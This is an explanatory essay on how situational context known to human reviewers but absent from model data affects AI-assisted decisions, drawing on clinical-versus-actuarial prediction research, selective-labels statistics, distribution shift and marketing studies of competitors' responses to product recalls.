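# Situational context in AI-assisted decisions: what models miss and when human review catches it

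## What does an experienced professional know that a model does not?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an action or estimates an outcome, and a person makes the final choice. Shops use such systems to plan promotions, and courts and hospitals use similar ones for bail and diagnosis. The system works from the data it is given, but the person usually knows other things as well. *Context* here means facts about the present situation that bear on a decision and are not in those data. Psychologists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about how much such knowledge is worth, and whether people who have it decide better than a formula without it.

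Suppose a chain of furniture shops uses a model to plan its promotions. The model recommends a discount campaign for next Monday because customers bought heavily in the same week last year. The marketing director knows three things that are not in the model's data. Monday is the first anniversary of a fire that killed eleven people in the town where the chain has its largest shop. Two weeks ago, her colleague in sales promised a department store that stocks the same sofas that the chain would not undercut it before the end of the month. And last year that week came just before Easter, when people were buying for visitors, but this year Easter is already over.

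The anniversary is an **event**, as are disasters and product recalls. The promise is part of a **relationship**, as would be the knowledge that a large client is close to leaving. Easter is about **timing**, a reason why this week differs from the same week last year. A careful analyst would have put Easter into the model from the start, and anyone who reads the local paper knows about the fire, but perhaps four people know about the promise. All three still count as *private information*, which means context that the human decision-maker has and the model lacks, even if many other people have it too. If the director lets the campaign run and it offends the town, the chain has made a *timing error*, an action that is acceptable on most days but does harm on this one.

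Business forecasters have long listed facts that a professional may know and a model does not. The Institute of Business Forecasting's glossary entry *Judgmental adjustment* gives the example of a product recall that changes a competitor's outlook after the software has produced its forecast. The online textbook OTexts, in *Judgmental adjustments*, lists promotions, large sporting events, holidays and recent events not yet in the data. *Use of contextual and model-based information in adjusting promotional forecasts* (Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes, 2023) adds the weather. These lists hardly mention relationships, but MediaPost's *AI Can Process Data, But Can't Read The Room*, a marketing opinion piece without supporting figures, includes office politics and whatever the chief executive has just promised the board.

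### Models, reviewers and overrides

The furniture chain's system is a *predictive model*, which estimates an outcome, such as next week's sales, from patterns in past records. A *language model* is an AI system trained on text. It can draft, advise and, with tools, search for current facts. With a search tool, it could find the anniversary of the fire, but not a promise that nobody wrote down.

In *human-in-the-loop review*, a person must approve an AI output, or may change it, before it takes effect. Changing or rejecting the output is an *override*. Accepting it without an independent check is *deference*, and researchers call the tendency to defer automation bias.

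In theory, private information improves a reviewer's decisions. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies an algorithm that selects which facts to show a person when its designer cannot tell what else that person knows. The best selection for someone with no private information is also minimax-optimal, meaning that it gives the best worst-case guarantee whatever the person knows. But the proof assumes a "sophisticated" person, who draws the right inferences from everything she sees and so cannot do worse by learning one more fact. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) reports simulations in which a human and a machine saw different features of the same cases. In one setting, their combined decision had a smaller error than either achieved alone. Unlike the simulated humans, real people may give too much weight to what they know,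 which is the central concern of the older literature.

### The broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, the informal judgement of any specialist, with statistical or actuarial prediction, which uses a rule based on the rates of past outcomes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells his most famous example. An actuarial table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. An observer who knows this will rightly cut the estimate to nearly zero. A *broken-leg cue* is a rare fact like this that makes a normally reliable prediction wrong in a single case.

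Meehl argued that when a clinician wants to overrule the table because a case seems special, others can check that judgment by counting how often the clinician has been right in such cases. If he has done worse than the table, they should ignore him.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the question in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). In nearly a hundred comparisons, the formula had almost always equalled or beaten the experts. The three also warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their changes introduce more errors than they correct.

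In the cinema example, the observer predicts better than the table only if more than about 44 per cent of the broken legs he reports are real. On an ordinary Friday, "he will go" is right nine times in ten and "he will stay at home" once in ten, so a false report of a broken leg loses the observer 0.8 of a correct prediction on average, while a true report gains him one.

That sum weights all errors equally, but the marketing director has reason not to. If a harmful launch would lose the chain ten times what a harmless one would earn, she should hold the campaign back whenever the chance of harm is above one in eleven. That policy could be sound even if most of her overrides proved unnecessary. But she has to estimate both the chance of harm and its cost, because nobody has figures for either.

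### Why formulas usually win

Meehl's original evidence was 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one selects. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces his verdict that in all but one of them the actuarial predictions were about equal to the clinician's or better. In one of the earliest, from the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 1,000 Illinois parole cases and counted how many of 21 factors favoured each prisoner. Two prison psychiatrists judged the same men. Their predictions of success were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, and their predictions of failure 30 and 51 per cent. Accounts of the count's accuracy differ. Meehl's book gives 76 per cent for success and 69 for failure, while Recht gives 86 and 51. On either account, the psychiatrists had no clear lead over the count, even though they could set doubtful cases aside.

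Later reviews had similar results. William Grove and colleagues (2000) analysed 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. According to Recht's summary, the mechanical method was clearly more accurate than the clinicians in 46 per cent of them, about as accurate in 48 per cent, and clearly less accurate in under 6 per cent. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) compiled 48 predictions. Statistical methods did better in 52 per cent of these, and clinicians did better in 10 per cent.

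Recht argues that this result is close to inevitable, given how researchers keep score. Put all cases with the same recorded features in one group, and let *q* be the share of the group in which the event happens. A forecaster must give every case in the group the same probability, *p*. Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

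and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The ideal forecast is therefore a rate. Nobody knows the rate for future cases, but if the future resembles the past, the rate in old records is a good guess, and supplying that guess is all that a statistical rule does. Recht's name for this is metrical determinism: once people agree to judge predictions by their average score, the choice of score has already settled which method is best.

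The proof holds only if the expert and the formula work from the same features. An observer who knows about the broken leg can split the group in two, and the proof then no longer shows that the table does better. The theory therefore does not settle the marketing director's case, and the more useful studies are those in which the expert had extra information.

In some of the studies Meehl reviewed, the professionals had more information than the formula. In 1939 a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students from their school rank and an aptitude score. Experienced counsellors had both numbers plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions correlated with the men's grades at 0.35, against the clerk's 0.45, and with the women's at 0.69, against 0.70. Neither difference was statistically significant.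 In a second study in Pollock's extracts, fourteen counsellors interviewed 543 students for up to an hour each, and eleven of the fourteen were less accurate than a two-variable equation. In an early measurement of overrides, counsellors who knew the equation's prediction before giving their own still tended to do worse than the equation, though that result was of borderline significance. However, an interview mostly gives a general impression of a student, which is weaker evidence than a specific fact such as a broken leg.

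A pricing experiment at an American metals retailer more closely resembles the furniture chain's case. The retailer's salespeople set a price for each order. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, modelled each salesperson's pricing from her own past prices. Over eight business days and more than 2,000 quotes, they showed salespeople the model's price for a random selection of quotes, which they could accept, adjust or replace with their own. Salespeople could still use what they had heard on the phone, for instance that an order was urgent and the client would pay more. Profit per product line was 11 per cent ($10.95) higher on the quotes where they saw the model's price.

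A model that copied a salesperson's pricing habits, without her private information, did better than she did, and Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer attribute the gain to consistency. People price the same order differently on different days, try to make up in the afternoon for a loss in the morning, and give too much weight to a vivid remark on the phone. Private information was still valuable. In simulations with an estimated model of demand, automatic pricing of every quote earned 4.9 per cent more than the salespeople did, while a mixed system that sent the complex and unusual quotes to a human earned 7.8 per cent more than they did. Eight days at one firm is too short a test to show whether a price that is profitable today loses a client next year, and a salesperson's knowledge of the relationship might matter most in preventing such losses.

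### When experience makes intuition reliable

If experts are sometimes worth hearing but often not, a reviewer needs a way to tell when to listen. The standard answer comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent his career on the errors of intuitive judgement, and Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. They agreed that skilled intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory. It follows that two conditions must hold for intuition to be skilled.

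1. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that have a stable relation to what happens next.
2. The person must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

Expert intuition depends on reliable cues and enough practice to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, and researchers who interviewed them in detail found cues that were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers lack reliable cues, since the price already reflects any public sign of a share's future value. A fire commander who faces a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding lacks the relevant practice, however many house fires he has fought. An expert's confidence doesn't show whether a judgment is sound, because people tend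 to feel confident when a story is coherent, even if the evidence for it is thin.

Reputational crises seem to be poor training for intuition, though Kahneman and Klein did not discuss them. Some reactions are surely predictable, since few people would defend a cheerful sale on the anniversary of a fatal fire in the town where it happened. It is much harder to predict which of a hundred mildly tactless campaigns will cause public anger. A marketing director also gets little practice, since she may face only a handful of crises in her career. If she cancels a campaign, she never learns whether anyone would have minded, and she can go on for years believing that each cancellation prevented a scandal. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments in which experience teaches the wrong lesson. Hogarth's example is a physician who felt patients' tongues to confirm his hunch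 that they were about to develop typhoid, and who infected them because he did not wash his hands.

None of this means the formula should make the decision. Kahneman and Klein recommend algorithms over human judges for rare outcomes such as loan defaults, but they also say an algorithm needs, among other things, a body of similar cases and a measurable criterion. A bank has thousands of similar loans and a clear record of which ones failed, while a furniture chain has no comparable cases or measure for predicting whether a town will be offended.

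The director's position is in one respect stronger than this suggests, because much of what she knows is fact rather than intuition. A colleague can confirm the date of the fire and the promise to the department store with a telephone call. Her sense that something is wrong with Monday may also deserve some trust, since Klein counts the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal among the marks of real expertise. Her forecast of how the town will react deserves less. Kahneman worries about professionals who carry their confidence over to tasks they have not mastered, and someone who has launched two hundred successful campaigns has had very little practice at predicting outrage.

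## Why can a model not learn this from historical data?

Most of the marketing director's objections to Monday's campaign are facts. A model could learn some of them, such as the date of Easter, if the chain trained it on more historical data. Others are harder to learn, and more data often doesn't help.

### What a missing fact is worth

Suppose the chain has records of 400 past launches. In 398 of them it earned 50,000. The other two took place during a rival's safety recall, and each lost 300,000. The recalls are not in the data, and the facts that are there, such as price and season, are the same for all 400 launches. The average result is

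(398 × 50,000 − 2 × 300,000) / 400 = 48,250

so the model predicts 48,250 for the next launch and recommends going ahead. Someone who knew about the recalls would have stopped two launches and saved 600,000, which is 1,500 per launch. Averaged like that, the knowledge improves results by about 3 per cent, and a manager might doubt that it justifies paying a reviewer. On each of the two days when it mattered, it was worth 300,000.

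The same figures show how many mistakes a reviewer can afford. Stopping a harmless launch costs 50,000, so twelve false alarms would use up the whole saving. She breaks even if one in seven of her stops is right. (The figures are invented, and whether a rival's recall really makes a launch dangerous is a separate question.)

The general formula uses three letters. *Y* is the outcome, *X* is the recorded data and *Z* is the context. E[*Y*|*X*] is the average outcome among cases with the same recorded data, and no other prediction from *X* alone has a smaller mean squared error. A person who also knows *Z* can predict E[*Y*|*X*,*Z*], which lowers the mean squared error by

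E[(E[*Y*|*X*,*Z*] − E[*Y*|*X*])²]

The gain is the squared change that the context makes to the best prediction, averaged over all cases. The formula works because the error that remains after using both *X* and *Z* averages zero in every group of cases that share the same values of both. That error is therefore uncorrelated with the change in the prediction, so the mean squares of the two add up to the model's original mean squared error. The gain is never negative, and it is zero only if the context never changes the prediction.

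In the example, knowing whether there is a recall raises the prediction by 1,750 in 398 cases and lowers it by 348,250 in two. The average of the squared changes is about 609 million, and the two recall launches account for more than 99 per cent of it. Its square root, about 24,700, is the model's typical error. Someone who knows about the recalls has no error. But the formula assumes that a person uses context perfectly, which the salespeople in the metals retailer's pricing experiment did not do.

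### Facts that nobody recorded

The promise to the department store is the simplest case, because nobody entered it in a database. With 4,000 launches instead of 400, the chain could estimate the average more precisely, but it would get the same recommendation because the table would still have no column for such promises.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, call such cases *algorithmically indistinguishable*: they look the same to the available models, though an expert may be able to tell them apart. Take a set of cases *S* and a class of models *F*, for instance all those that the chain could realistically build. The set is α-indistinguishable if, for every model *f* in *F*,

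|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ α

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The condition means that, within the set, the covariance between any model's predictions and the outcome is no more than a small amount, α. The 400 launches meet it with α equal to zero, because any model must give the same prediction for identical data. If an expert's predictions rise and fall with the outcome within such a set, she adds something that none of the models does.

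Alur and colleagues prove that a simple regression on the expert's prediction, fitted separately within each set, can then beat every model in *F*. When outcomes and predictions run from 0 to 1, the squared error falls by at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's prediction and the outcome, minus 2α. This guarantee is weak for rare facts. If a profit counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a director who foresaw both losses and raised no false alarms would have a covariance of only 0.005. The guaranteed gain is about 0.0001, although the actual gain is fifty times larger.

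In one experiment, Alur and colleagues compared how well three radiologists and eight leading algorithms detected collapsed lungs on 500 chest X-rays. Neither group was clearly better overall. But on 148 of the images (29.6 per cent), all eight algorithms diagnosed a collapse. Among these patients, the radiologists correctly cleared 19 to 48 per cent of those without a collapsed lung, but missed 7 to 27 per cent of those with one. The experiment treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, which may slightly favour the three being tested. Those three saw only the X-rays, as the algorithms did, so they were reading the same data differently, and a better algorithm might learn to do the same.

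A second experiment is closer to the director's situation. People looked at photographs of groups who had just tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. An algorithm made the same guesses from only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2 per cent of the time, against 67.3 per cent for the best set of human guessers. Yet among photographs that the algorithm scored similarly, the human guesses still helped to predict which groups had succeeded, so people were using information that the 33 features left out.

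### Events too rare to learn from

Even if the chain adds a column for rivals' recalls and fills it in for all 400 launches, two bad launches are too few to learn from. A yes-or-no feature that is true of one launch in ten has about a 1 per cent chance of being true of both bad launches by accident, so in a table with 300 such columns, about three will match both. The data therefore can't separate the effect of the recall from that of, say, the new delivery firm.

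For this reason, many learning methods pull the estimate for a small group towards the overall average. If a method gives that average the weight of 13 launches, its prediction for a launch during a recall is

(2 × (−300,000) + 13 × 48,250) / 15 ≈ 1,800

This is still a profit, so the model recommends the launch. The method is usually sensible, because most odd patterns in two cases are due to chance. The director does not need the two cases if she has good reason to expect a recall to hurt the launch. She may not have any such cases, since if one launch in 200 coincides with a recall, there is a 13 per cent chance that 400 launches include none.

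Weather researchers can test the effect of rarity by deleting rare events from a model's training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one version of the AI model FourCastNet without any cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. It was about as accurate on ordinary weather as the version trained on the full data, but this was no evidence of how it would do on extreme storms. When tested on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class, it forecast far weaker storms, and nothing in its output indicated the error. However, when the researchers deleted strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast some of them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A furniture chain might likewise learn from other firms' launches, if somebody collected data on them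 and they were similar enough to its own.

Newer weather models do better on some extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, point out that a model trained to minimise squared error predicts an average, which mutes extremes by design. The chain's 48,250 is an average of this kind, since no launch ever earned that sum. Wessel and colleagues tested AI models that produce many possible forecasts. Of the record-breaking temperatures of 2022, 39 to 45 per cent exceeded every forecast in the leading physics-based ensemble, but only 9 to 17 per cent exceeded every forecast from the AI model WeatherNext2. Cyclones are still harder. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the same model, under its research name FGN, predicted storm positions better than the physics-based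 ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but still tended to underestimate their peak winds.

Rarity therefore does not always prevent a model from learning, but weather models have advantages that a shop's model lacks. They learn from decades of measurements across the globe, and a record temperature in one town is often ordinary elsewhere. A probabilistic model of the chain's launches could at best give a 0.5 per cent chance of a heavy loss. That is more informative than the figure of 48,250, but it would be the same for every launch unless the model also had information about the recall and enough cases to learn its effect.

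### Conditions that have changed

All these calculations assume that future cases resemble past ones, and in the spring of 2020 many did not. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (2021), a study of an airline pricing model, distinguishes two kinds of change. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change, for example if customers start booking closer to departure. In *concept drift*, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so that a customer who books three weeks ahead no longer behaves as such customers used to. Concept drift is the more serious problem for a model, because the relation it learned no longer holds.

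The grocery delivery service Instacart used a model to predict whether a shop would have an item in stock. Vanian (2020) reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that a measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93 to 61 per cent when customers began to stockpile toilet paper and eggs in mid-March. The engineers cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days and updated the predictions every hour instead of every three. By June the measure had recovered to about 85 per cent.

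*Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) warns, however, that a retailer that discards all its pre-pandemic data may have too little left to train a model on. Sales records from the pandemic could also be misleading, since a shop that has run out of flour records no sales of it, even if many people want to buy some.

*The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) compared errors in day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand with those from 2019. After the stay-at-home orders, hourly errors grew in New York and Florida, but California's average error shrank.

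Training only on recent data makes the problem of rarity worse for the furniture chain. If its 400 launches cover eight years, it has about 50 a year, and there is a 78 per cent chance that the latest year's data includes no launch during a recall. People have an advantage over the model because they knew about the pandemic before it had changed many sales records, but a manager who knows that an event has happened still doesn't know how many sofas she will sell.

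### Harm that the sales figures leave out

A model learns to predict the outcome its designers choose, which is often a stand-in for what they care about. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives the example of using the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needs. Shops usually use sales as the stand-in.

In a variant of the 400-launch example, the two bad launches each earned 50,000 in the week they ran. Each then caused 350,000 in damage over the following year, as customers gradually left and a department store cancelled its orders. The total loss is the same as before, but the sales records now contain 400 successes. The model predicts 50,000 every time and always matches the records, so adding a column for recalls would not improve it. The chain cares about *Y* − *H*, where *H* is the later harm, but it trained its model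 on *Y*.

The common view that extra inputs can only improve a model or leave it unchanged, described in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, holds at most for predictions of the recorded outcome. If provocative advertisements sell well in their first week, better inputs could make the model better at picking the ones that offend people. The chain could try to measure reputational harm, *H*, through complaints or customer surveys, but the harm builds up slowly, and a lost customer is hard to trace to one campaign. The director can at least take the harm into account without a figure for it.

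### Campaigns that staff stopped

A cancelled campaign gives the director no feedback and leaves no outcome in the chain's records. Statisticians call this missing data the *selective labels* problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) writes the decision as *D*. Here, *D* is 1 when the launch runs and its outcome is recorded, and 0 when the launch is cancelled and the outcome is missing. The model therefore trains only on launches that people allowed. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the same decision system that the new model is meant to improve.

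If the staff always stop a certain kind of launch, the model has no examples of it and must extrapolate from other launches. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that such predictions will not necessarily be correct. The result can be worse if the staff stop only some of these launches. Suppose 20 planned launches coincide with a recall. The staff know which recalls involve serious injuries, so they stop the 15 launches that would have done harm and let the five harmless ones run. The records then show only harmless launches during recalls. If the chain relied on those records and stopped using staff review, it would run all 20 launches, including the 15 harmful ones.

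A machine-learning program trained on hospital records made the same kind of error when it learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

Statisticians can correct for missing outcomes under certain conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single estimate by assuming that the decision is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded data, and that every kind of case has some chance of going ahead. When staff act on information that is not in the records, the first assumption fails and the method can give only a range. Other methods use disagreement between managers. If one manager stops a launch and another lets a similar one run, the second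 launch shows how the first might have turned out. These methods do not help with launches that every manager would stop.

### What a language model lacks

A language model has less trouble with rare events. Its training text probably includes many accounts of product recalls and tasteless advertisements, so it can warn against a badly timed launch without the chain's two cases. But that text ends at the training cutoff date, so without a search tool, the model has no information about a recall that a rival announced last week.

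Users also leave out facts they could easily have typed. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks whether coffee is good for you without mentioning that they are pregnant or have high blood pressure. A manager who asks for a cheerful email for Monday most needs a warning about the fire if she has forgotten it, but in that case she will probably not mention it.

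### The argument that context is worth little

Iakovlev and Liang (2024) begin *The Value of Context* with the surgeon Atul Gawande's version of the broken-leg example, then argue that such cases may matter less than they seem to. They compare an algorithm that uses many facts, the same ones for everybody, with a human who uses fewer but can choose them to suit the case. A doctor does this when she asks a patient about something unusual.

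In Iakovlev and Liang's model, *n* yes-or-no facts describe each case, and some function of those facts determines the outcome. Both evaluators, human and AI, always have a few standard facts. The *value of context* is the most that the person being evaluated can gain if the human evaluator also learns a limited share of the remaining, nonstandard facts, chosen in that person's favour. Iakovlev and Liang prove that, under two assumptions, the expected value of context shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

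1. **Exchangeability.** Nobody knows in advance what any particular nonstandard fact does. If two such facts swapped labels, or if "yes" and "no" swapped places for one of them, beliefs about the outcome would stay the same.
2. **Constant unpredictability.** A longer list of facts allows a more complicated relation between facts and outcome, but the outcome is no easier or harder to predict overall.

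A small example shows why the value shrinks. Suppose there are 20 nonstandard facts, and a coin toss assigns an outcome of +1 or −1 to every possible combination of them. An evaluator who learns two facts must average over the 2¹⁸ (262,144) combinations of the other 18, and the average of that many coin tosses is very close to zero. There are 211 ways to reveal at most two of the 20 facts, and even the most favourable one will typically move the estimate by less than 0.01. A longer list offers more ways to choose, but the averages shrink so quickly that even the best choice typically moves the estimate less.

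Iakovlev and Liang conclude that a person who wants an accurate evaluation should usually prefer the algorithm. Under mild conditions, an algorithm with 90 per cent of the nonstandard facts beats a human with the best-chosen 10 per cent when there are at least 14 facts. They also suggest a second reading, in which an algorithm uses the standard facts and a human manager proposes extra ones. The manager's additions then typically won't make the predictions much more accurate.

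Iakovlev and Liang also prove that, under the two assumptions, the expected gain of even whoever gains most shrinks to zero. Under those assumptions, human review therefore can't be defended by arguing that context is worth little on average but a great deal in a rare case, like the 300,000 in the launch example. Anyone who thinks that example is realistic has to reject one of the assumptions.

The theorem's weak assumption is exchangeability. We know in advance that a broken leg keeps people at home, so swapping "broken" and "sound" would change what we expect the professor to do. The broken leg also moves the estimate sharply, however many other facts about him are unknown. In the theorem, by contrast, any handful of facts loses its influence as the list of facts grows.

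Iakovlev and Liang accept that their result can fail for facts with known effects. Their example is a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 disaster and knows that this raises his risk of thyroid disease. The result can also fail when a few facts contain most of the information and a person can disclose all of them. However, they prove that the other facts still add little in expectation beyond those with known effects. Their model also excludes information that a human has and an algorithm cannot get, such as the promise to the department store.

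The theorem therefore gives the director less reason to defer to the model when she can name a fact and say which way it should move sales. She can say in advance that a sale on the anniversary of the fire may offend people and that breaking the promise may lose the chain a customer, even if she cannot say how large either effect will be. If she only feels that this is an odd month for sofas, and can name neither a fact nor a direction, the theorem gives her a good reason to prefer the model.

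## Is it a mistake to launch a campaign during a rival's recall?

Sometimes it is. During a recall, a competitor's customers look for alternatives, and a campaign that week may bring them in. It may also reach people who have become nervous about every brand of the product, or make the advertiser seem to be profiting from an accident. In the 400-launch example, both launches during a recall lost money, but those figures were made up. Real companies that launched campaigns during a rival's recall have had both good and bad results.

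*Spillover* is the effect of one firm's crisis on the sales or reputation of its rivals. It is positive when customers leave the recalled brand for a competitor, and negative when they come to distrust the competitor too. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Brands Change Their Advertising Spending*, explain the difference with a theory from psychology. News of a recall brings similar brands to mind, and buyers decide whether it is relevant to those brands. They avoid the rivals too if they think the fault is common in the industry, but see them as the obvious alternative if they think only one firm has it.

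Suppose a competitor of the furniture chain recalls a sofa bed because its frame can collapse. If customers blame only the competitor, the chain's campaign earns 80,000. If they start to distrust sofa beds in general, it loses 300,000, and this happens in one recall out of five. A model that knows only that there is a recall should predict

0.8 × 80,000 − 0.2 × 300,000 = 4,000

and recommend the launch. A director who cancelled every launch during a recall would earn nothing, which is hardly worse. But a director who could tell the two kinds of recall apart would average 64,000. These figures are invented as well, but they show why it would not help much to add a column for rivals' recalls to the chain's sales history. The column would mix two opposite effects, and the chain needs to know which of them to expect.

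### When distrust spreads to other brands

Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, ran three experiments to find out when a scandal damages beliefs about competing brands and about the whole product category. Later researchers have predicted from this work that a scandal should spread more easily if it involves several brands or an expensive one, and less easily if one firm takes the blame.

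Cleeren, van Heerde and Dekimpe (2012), in *Rising From the Ashes*, tested these predictions on household purchases after 60 grocery recalls in Britain and the Netherlands. Only the last prediction held up. Purchases in the category fared better when the recalled brand publicly accepted blame, presumably because this cleared the other brands. The number of recalled brands and their price made no significant difference.

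In *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, Borah and Tellis (2016) found that during a series of car recalls, online complaints about one car tended to precede complaints about another. The pattern was strongest between brands from the same country, and stronger from a dominant brand to a lesser one than the other way round. They followed online talk about 48 models from four brands and used vector autoregression, which predicts each series from its own recent values and those of the others. According to the University of Washington (2015), where Borah worked, a Toyota recall set off negative talk about Honda and Nissan, and a rival lost $7.3 million of market value on average over six days. Ames (2017), writing for the American Marketing Association, reports that other brands share 67 to 74 per cent of the effect of negative talk about one.

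The $7.3 million is a small sum for a large car maker, even if those percentages sound alarming. Borah and Tellis also found the opposite effect in the same data. Negative talk about a recalled car raised the sales of its nearest rival from another country.

The pattern for restaurants is different. Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants* describes an experiment with fictional food poisoning outbreaks at real chains. An outbreak at a famous fast-food chain put people off its direct competitor but had little effect on lesser-known chains. An outbreak at a lesser-known chain put people off both famous and lesser-known chains, and even off a casual dining restaurant. So a manager can't assume that only a market leader's crisis is dangerous, although people who read about an imaginary outbreak may not eat where they say they will.

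### What happens to rivals that advertise

In June 1996 Kraft recalled its two Australian peanut butter brands, which together had 70 per cent of the market, after a salmonella outbreak in which more than 100 people fell ill. The brands were off the shelves for 21 weeks. Their main competitor, Sanitarium, ran newspaper and radio advertisements saying that its peanut butter was not contaminated, then a television campaign saying that it had always roasted its own peanuts. Van Heerde, Helsen and Dekimpe (2007), in *The Impact of a Product-Harm Crisis on Marketing Effectiveness*, studied nearly five years of weekly sales at the leading supermarket chain in New South Wales.

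Sanitarium's advertising in the state rose 36-fold, from an average of AU$607 a week before the recall to AU$21,925 during it. Its sales at the chain tripled, from 1,780 to 5,319 kilos a week, then fell to an average of 2,612 after Kraft came back. Van Heerde and colleagues describe this as a return to the earlier level, though it is still almost 50% higher.

Sanitarium's sales would have risen even without advertising, because most of the competition was gone. Van Heerde and colleagues estimate that its advertisements had a fairly weak effect on sales. The extra peanut butter brought in roughly AU$24,000 a week at this one chain, before any costs, and the extra advertising cost about AU$21,000. Working out whether the campaign paid for itself would also require sales figures from other shops.

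The same figures also contain signs of distrust. Kraft's two brands had sold about 12,500 kilos a week at the chain, and Sanitarium's gain replaced little more than a quarter of that. Some shoppers may have bought smaller brands, but people also ate less peanut butter. When Kraft returned, its advertising helped Sanitarium's sales too, perhaps because it reassured people that peanut butter was safe.

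A denial like Sanitarium's can backfire by giving customers a suspicion they did not have. But in this case most shoppers had probably heard about the outbreak and were already wondering which brands were safe. Sanitarium could also tell them that the contamination came from Kraft's outside supplier of peanuts and that Sanitarium roasted its own. A competitor that bought from the same supplier could not have run that campaign.

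Cleeren and colleagues studied 60 recalls, using records from panels of 25,000 British and 6,000 Dutch households to compare purchases in the year before each recall with those in the year after. When the recalled brand had accepted blame, extra advertising in the category did less to raise purchases. The researchers suggest that shoppers then question a competitor's motives and see its campaign as "chasing ambulances". Wide newspaper coverage made advertising more effective, although the evidence for this is weaker.

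They conclude that if a recalled brand has had to accept blame, a competitor's campaign to win over its customers will not work and may backfire. Their data don't quite support this. They measure category advertising as the combined spending of the recalled brand and its five largest competitors, and the outcome they measure is purchases across the whole category. A competitor could take many customers from the recalled brand without changing total category purchases. A comparison of whole years is also little help in deciding whether to launch on a particular Monday.

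Fang and colleagues looked at the competitors separately. In October 2014 Volkswagen recalled a car called the New Sagitar in China. Over 31 weeks and in 308 regions, Fang and colleagues tracked advertising for 62 models that buyers might choose instead. After the recall:

- total advertising for these models fell by 50 per cent on average
- advertising about price rose by 25 per cent
- advertising about quality fell by 71 per cent
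- advertising about the brand in general did not change significantly.

The rivals' sales rose by 35.3 per cent on average, but each 10,000 yuan a rival spent on advertising reduced that gain by 23.1 per cent. The harm came from advertisements about quality, which, Fang and colleagues argue, prompted buyers to compare the car with the recalled one. On this evidence, the furniture chain's discount campaign would be safer than one promoting the strength of its sofa beds.

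This result comes from comparing the weeks before and after the recall, so other changes in the car market that autumn could explain part of it. Managers also choose their advertising budgets for reasons researchers can't see. But Fang and colleagues found the same pattern after a second car recall in China. If they are right, this is another case of concept drift, because a model trained on ordinary weeks, when more advertising usually brings more sales, would have given these car makers bad advice.

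### The offers to Toyota owners in 2010

In January 2010 Toyota recalled 2.3 million vehicles in the United States because their accelerator pedals could stick. It had already recalled 4.2 million because floor mats could trap the pedal. On 26 January it stopped selling eight models, and within two days several competitors were making offers to its customers. CNNMoney (2010) listed the terms, and the Associated Press's *Toyota's Pain Means Big Breaks For Big 3* gave the sales for February, the first full month after Toyota stopped selling those models.

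| Company | Offer to Toyota owners | US sales, February 2010 against February 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | Up to $1,000, or interest-free finance, until the end of February | nearly +12% |
| Ford | $1,000, also open to Honda owners | +43% |
| Hyundai | $1,000 on three models, for a few days | +11% |
| Chrysler | $1,000 for owners of certain Toyota models, or for anyone ending a Toyota lease | +0.5% |
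| Honda | None from the company | +13% |
| Toyota | (recalled brand) | −9% |

Such offers are common in the American car trade. General Motors said it was responding to dealers, who had heard from worried Toyota owners asking for help. One of its executives told Fox News that dealers had received thousands of calls. Ford denied that its offer had anything to do with the recall.

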